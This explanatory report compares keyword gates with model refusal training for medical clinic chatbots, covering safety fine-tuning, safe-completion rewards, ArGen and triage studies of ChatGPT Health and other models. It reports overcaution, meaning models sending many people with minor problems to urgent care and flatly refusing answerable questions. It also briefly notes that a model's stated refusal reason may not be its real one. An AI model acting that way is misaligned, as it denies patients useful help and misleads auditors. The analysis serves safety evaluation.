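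The gynaecology system caught all 10 emergencies in its test, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 69%. By the rule of three, a clinic needs about 300 emergency messages without a single miss to claim 99% sensitivity, and another 300 for each additional language.

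## Gates compared with refusal training

A clinic could also pass every message to the language model without a gate. Developers train their models to decline some requests and to recognise when someone needs urgent help, and this training covers far more wordings than any list of patterns. But the training is harder to inspect than a list, and the clinic usually can't change it.

### How a model learns to refuse

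Before safety training, a language model has only learned to continue text, and it may continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Developers usually change this in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate example answers. They might pair a harmful request with a short refusal and a harmless one with a full answer. The model then tends to refuse similar requests that weren't in the examples, but nobody has written down exactly which requests it will refuse.

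The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. *ArGen* (Madan, 2025) describes two common ways of grading. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices how to score new answers. Constitutional AI replaces much of this human work with a model that judges answers against a written list of principles. Ordinary code can also supply part of the score, for example by deducting points when an answer lacks a required warning.

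OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models to reason about a written safety policy before answering, a method called deliberative alignment. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, outline how OpenAI makes the training examples:

```
1  prompt + safety policy  ->  a model writes its reasoning and an answer
2  a judge model with the policy  ->  discards unsafe answers
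3  training example: prompt alone  ->  the same reasoning and answer
```

The final example leaves out the policy, so the model has to learn to apply it from memory. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for correctly complying or refusing.

### From flat refusals to partial answers

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI found that this all-or-nothing training made models too sensitive to the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a question about igniting fireworks material from a distance when it was worded as an engineering calculation, but refused a blunter request for the same information. A keyword rule can fail in much the same way.

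For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed the training to judge the safety of the answer instead of the intent behind the question. The model learns to choose between three kinds of response. It answers harmless questions directly and declines dangerous ones with a reason and a safer alternative. In between, it gives a "safe completion", which offers general guidance but leaves out the details that could cause harm. One grader scores how helpful the answer is (h) and another how safe it is (s), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

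```
r = h × s
```

The table uses invented scores to show how this might work for a patient who missed yesterday's blood pressure tablets and asks whether to double today's.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, take both now" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Explains why doubling can be risky, and says what the leaflet covers and when to call a pharmacist | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

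A flat refusal is perfectly safe but earns almost nothing, so the training favours the third answer.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. In an experiment that changed only the safety training, the new method gave safer answers to questions with unclear intent and was about as safe on openly harmful ones. On the harmful prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The prompts concerned topics such as crime, sexual content, hate speech and private data, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model will recognise a heart attack.

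Partial answers can also be a problem for clinics. OpenAI's policy defines what counts as safe general guidance, but a booking assistant may not be allowed to give any medical guidance. If a clinic relied on an older model's flat refusals, a newer model might give its patients some advice.

### ArGen and coded rules in the training reward

ArGen tries to train a medical assistant to follow an operator's own rules. Madan, its only author, started with a Llama 3.2 model with about one billion parameters and aimed to create roughly 6,000 synthetic prompts. They included routine and urgent medical questions, unrelated questions, and prompts that mixed medical and unrelated topics, such as a health concern that drifts into financial advice.

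For each answer, Google's Gemini scores safety, staying within medical scope, and helpfulness. The code combines the scores with penalties for breaking rules:

```
R = P_scope × (0.3 × safety + 0.4 × scope + 0.3 × helpfulness) + P_sev
```

An answer that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and breaks no rules earns 0.80. If an answer goes far outside the permitted scope, P_scope becomes 0, which cancels all the points it earned. A major violation also sets P_sev to −1, so the total is −1 regardless of the other scores.

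This makes the rules explicit during training, but they work only as an incentive, so the trained model may still break a rule when a patient's question differs from the training prompts. It also isn't entirely clear how much of the scoring depends on rules, because Madan describes the scope check as keyword lists in one place and as a language model's classification in another.

The paper reports a 70.9% improvement over the original model in staying within scope. That figure alone doesn't show how often the trained model still goes out of scope.

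Madan also argues that ArGen lets operators change rules in minutes. In his example, a British medical assistant has to follow new restrictions on antibiotic advice, and a compliance team edits a policy file instead of retraining the model. But the published demonstration has no filter before or after the model, so a new rule can influence answers only through further training. Adding a gate, or an output filter that checked each live answer against the file, would make the quick change possible.

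### The ChatGPT Health evaluation

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how urgently it told people to seek care. *Nature Medicine* published their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in February.

The researchers wrote 30 medical cases in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 scenarios under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or relatives played down the symptoms, and whether something made care hard to reach. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency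 department now.

The best-known result is that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended care that was not urgent enough. This figure represents 33 of 64 responses. Only four of the 60 scenarios had the emergency department as their single correct answer, and those four covered just two conditions:

| Condition | Responses that were not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 28 of 32 |
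| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta (added later) | 0 of 128 |

The last row comes from a supplementary test on 27 January. Including it would lower the overall rate to 17%, but that number would mean little because it depends on which emergencies the researchers chose. The results show more clearly that the product recognised textbook emergencies but often underestimated worsening asthma. Several of the asthma responses described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

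In the published peer review of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, one reviewer objected that the emergency result depended on two conditions, mainly asthma. The reviewer also pointed out that the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests, because changing details such as race had little effect on the answers.

ChatGPT Health also recommended more urgent care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses about problems that patients could safely monitor at home. In cases where two levels of urgency were acceptable, the share of recommendations that changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. About half of all changes were towards less urgent care.

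The researchers separately tested when ChatGPT Health displayed its "Help is available" banner, which links to the 988 crisis line. They used seven cases of suicidal thoughts, again in two versions and 16 conditions.

| Patient's message | Banner appeared |
|---|---|
| Active suicidal thoughts, with a method | 16 of 96 |
| Active suicidal thoughts, without a method | 23 of 96 |
| Passive thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up | 2 of 32 |

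The banner appeared less often when the patient described a method, although that patient may be in more danger. But all 23 banners in the second row came from one case. The researchers call that patient's thoughts passive in the case's title but active in the table. Moving the case to the third row would leave no banners in the second. They also told the reviewers they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and the severity of the case. It is safer to conclude that the banner was unreliable than that describing a method suppressed it.

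The study tested a finished product, so it can't show how well refusal training works on its own. The platform adds the banner below the model's answer, and OpenAI's instructions and other safeguards may have influenced the answer too. For mental health, the model's advice may have been more reliable than the banner. In the psychiatric cases with a single correct urgency level, only one of 64 recommendations was not urgent enough. The model still answers when the banner appears, so the banner isn't a gate.

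### Replications with other models

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) questioned whether patients would see the same errors. They gave the 60 scenarios to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but used only one of the 16 conditions. They also rewrote the scenarios as ordinary patient messages and varied how the models could answer. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios.

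| Message | Answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original structured format | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | One letter | 20.8% |

The 50% may not be a true replication of the original result. The two models that scored the answers had to assign each one a single level, and they gave every under-triaged answer in that row "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of those answers told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if certain things happened. A physician who checked some of the hardest examples also doubted that the asthma patient necessarily needed an emergency department.

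The researchers used the models directly, without ChatGPT Health's instructions and safeguards. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four scenarios when given the same version. The researchers also acknowledge that a different format may change the advice as well as its score. Their results make the 51.6% a poor estimate of how often current models fail in emergencies, but don't show that ChatGPT Health was safe.

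The error rate was lower for mental health emergencies. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues tested 15 models in March 2026 on 112 cases, a quarter of them emergencies (*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 2026). The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency responses, or 5.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 15.9%. All 23 still recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. The under-triage rate was 8.1% when the researchers instead used clinicians' ratings to define the emergencies.

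In 763 of 786 wrong answers, the models recommended more urgent care than the case required. They chose the right level of care for only 19.6% of the cases that needed an appointment within a week. A model without a gate may therefore catch most emergencies but still send many people to hospital unnecessarily.

These results probably overstate the models' ability, because the messages were much more complete than most patients' messages. Another model wrote them and included every fact needed for the decision, and their median length was 564 words. The instructions also identified the task as psychiatric triage. All the models in both studies date from March 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

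### Seven points of comparison

| | Gate | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Recognises only the wordings its patterns cover | Recognises many new wordings, but nobody can list which |
| Consistency | Same verdict for the same text and session | Can vary between runs and with irrelevant details |
| Needless refusal | Stops harmless messages that contain alarming words | Can be too cautious about minor problems |
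| Partial help | Only what the fixed reply contains | Can answer the safe part of a question |
| Speed of change | The clinic can edit a rule in minutes | The developer may need days or weeks |
| Audit | The log names the rule | There is usually no single rule to name |
| New model or further training | The rules stay the same | Someone has to test the behaviour again |

The repeatability of rules matters most in borderline cases, where a model can change its answer without any new medical information. In a preliminary study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same asthma case 25 times and asked it to choose a lettered option. It chose the emergency department four times. When it could answer in its own words, it recommended emergency care all 25 times.

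The two kinds of needless refusal are hard to compare. A gate might send a student to a crisis line for mentioning suicide in an essay question, while a model would probably understand the question. But the model might needlessly tell someone with a sore throat to see a doctor tomorrow. The triage studies used invented medical cases and included no questions about parking or appointments, so they can't show whether a gate or refusal training would wrongly stop more of a clinic's ordinary messages.

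A clinic can change the model's behaviour quickly, without retraining, by rewriting the system prompt. But in Reddy and Reddy's test, a strict system prompt stopped 11 of 50 unsafe prompts, while the keyword filter stopped 26. Madan estimates that retraining with human feedback takes days and Constitutional AI takes days to weeks, though he doesn't report measuring either. A gate's rule takes effect as soon as the clinic installs it, although testing it properly may take longer than writing it.

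A model trained to reason about a policy may produce a trace such as "this is disallowed, so I must refuse". An auditor can learn more from that trace than from a bare refusal, but the stated reason may not be the real one. The reward in a system like ArGen can show why an answer scored well during training, but not which rule led the trained model to refuse a particular patient.

The last row of the table matters whenever a clinic upgrades its model. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer versions of four models:

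| Model family | Change in overall accuracy | Change in emergencies recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | −5.4 points | +7.1 points |
| Gemini Pro | +25.0 points | −3.6 points |
| GPT-5 | −2.7 points | No change |
| Grok | +6.8 points | +4.2 points |

The last column covers only 28 emergency cases, so a difference of 3.6 points is a single case, too little to show that the newer Gemini is more dangerous. But the results do show that overall accuracy can improve a lot without any improvement in emergencies, so a clinic should test emergencies separately after each upgrade.

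Written policies that a model interprets have the same weakness, because their effect depends on the model. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) turned internal design documents for two business applications into instructions for an input judge. For a human resources assistant, GPT-4o classified 73% of the test messages correctly, while Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller model, classified 40% correctly with the same instructions.

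Further training can also undo a model's good behaviour. In the Duke study of checks on a model's answers, fine-tuning raised the rate of unsupervised violations by 13 to 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning would not have changed a gate's patterns, but more of the messages the gate allowed might have received bad answers.

### The case for each, and the replies

The best argument for relying on training is that patients describe their problems in more ways than anyone can anticipate. A woman might write that her father is "talking funny and one side of his face has gone", without using the word "stroke". A capable model would very likely recognise the emergency, while a gate without a suitable pattern would allow the message. Models also improve with each generation, but a pattern stays the same until someone rewrites it. If the model will handle the difficult messages anyway, the clinic might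 reasonably question the need to maintain hundreds of rules for the easy ones.

The clinic can't control when the developer changes the model or know in advance which details in a message will change the model's answer. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappeared when researchers added normal test results to a message about taking pills. The banner is separate from the model but may also depend on a learned component. A simple pattern for "taking a lot of pills" would match with or without the test results. For explicit emergencies, a few dozen patterns need very little computing power and guarantee that a recognised message gets the approved reply.

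Supporters of gates can add that a clinic can fix a gate's mistakes itself. If the gate misses a patient's emergency in the morning, a clinician can approve a new pattern for those words that afternoon. Reporting a model's failure to its developer might eventually lead to better training, but the clinic couldn't promise the patient's family that the problem was solved.

The counterargument is that the messages a gate recognises most reliably, such as "I think I'm having a stroke", are also the ones that capable models rarely get wrong. ChatGPT Health had no failures in 128 responses to textbook emergencies, which supports this, although the responses covered only four conditions. If the clinic's model handles nearly all of these messages correctly, the gate will rarely change the outcome but will still raise false alarms.

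A gate is therefore more useful to a clinic that runs a small model, to save money or to keep data on its own computers, than to one that uses a leading model. Even with a leading model, patterns for explicit emergencies seem worth having, because a single missed emergency can be fatal and most false alarms are not. The argument is weaker for rules that block ordinary medical questions, because a capable model might give a useful answer and the fixed reply does not.

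People can deliberately evade both gates and refusal training.

### Errors that remain with both

A clinic can combine the two by sending the model only the messages that the gate allows. An emergency then goes unrecognised only if both miss it:

```
missed by both = missed by gate × share of those that the model also misses
```

Suppose the gate misses 10% of emergencies, so 100 out of every 1,000 reach the model. If the model misses half of those, the two together miss 50, or 5% of all emergencies. If the model misses 80% of them, the total rises to 80, or 8%.

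The model may miss a larger share of the emergencies that get past the gate than of emergencies in general. The gate has already removed the clearly worded messages, and the rest may be unusually difficult for the model as well. If the clinic tested the model on a broad collection of emergencies and found that it missed half, it could easily assume the same rate for the messages that get past the gate and underestimate how many the model would miss.

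Rule authors and model developers both tend to start from standard descriptions of emergencies. A pattern for a suicidal crisis matches a statement of intent, and the models in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study seem to have relied on similar signs. When they under-triaged an emergency, they often identified severe deterioration but cited the absence of active suicidal intent or current violence. ChatGPT Health similarly relied on the asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences. A gate could therefore miss an emergency that lacks the usual signs, and the model could then reassure the patient.

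Unusual language can have the same effect. If someone describes chest pain with a regional idiom, the gate may have no pattern for it and the model may have seen few examples of it in training. Very short messages are also difficult for both. "It's happening again" contains nothing for a pattern to match, and a model can't identify the danger either unless it knows what happened before. The model can at least ask what is happening, which a gate can do only if someone has written a suitable fixed question.

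The messages in the psychiatric study were long and complete, unlike the ones most likely to get past a gate, so its 5.5% can't be put into the formula to show that a gate with a 10% miss rate would leave only 0.55% of emergencies unrecognised. Asking the model how confident it is wouldn't help much to catch missed emergencies, because the models reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

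The clinic can measure how often the gate and refusal training fail on the same emergencies. It can collect the test emergencies that the gate missed, send each one to the model several times, and have a clinician judge the answers. The test set should include messages in every language the clinic serves, since both controls may be weak in the same language.

Combining a gate with refusal training reduces misses but increases needless refusals. If the gate wrongly stops 3% of ordinary messages and the model wrongly refuses 2% of the rest, patients get a needless refusal for about 4.9% of ordinary messages (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.02). The model can catch an emergency that the gate missed, but it can't correct the gate's false alarms because it never receives those messages.

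### Better answers that patients never see

Every block also deprives the user of the answer the model would have given. Suppose a patient writes, "I have type 1 diabetes and I've been really thirsty and feeling sick. Is this ketoacidosis?" A rule against diagnosis requests would match this message, and the gate might reply that it can't diagnose and that the patient should contact a health professional.

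The models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested gave much more useful advice for a similar case. The typical answer was that it looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check them. A test that counted only unsafe answers would still score the block as a success.

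About 60% of the models' free-text answers recommended more urgent care if a particular symptom or measurement was present, and 37% asked the patient at least one direct question. An operator can build some of these conditions and questions into a gate with fixed questions and buttons, but someone has to write a separate sequence of questions for each problem.

For the ketoacidosis message, the clinic could write an escalation rule for people with diabetes who report thirst, vomiting or sickness. It could also replace the general refusal with a fixed reply that lists the warning signs of a diabetic emergency. If neither the law nor clinic policy forbids medical advice, the clinic could allow the message and display approved emergency advice above the model's answer.

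The harm a blocking rule does also depends on which model the clinic uses. A rule that protected patients from a weak model in 2024 may now block good advice from a stronger one. Before each upgrade, staff could run a sample of previously blocked messages through the new model in a test system, where patients would not see the answers, and ask clinicians to compare those answers with the fixed replies.

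That comparison has to cover rare dangerous answers as well as average quality. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study, a clinician rated 20 of 23 answers as safe, in a small sample that deliberately included difficult cases. A clinic might decide that the better answers justify removing the rule for a question about cutting down on caffeine, but three answers in 23 not rated safe would be a good reason to keep it for a question about insulin doses.
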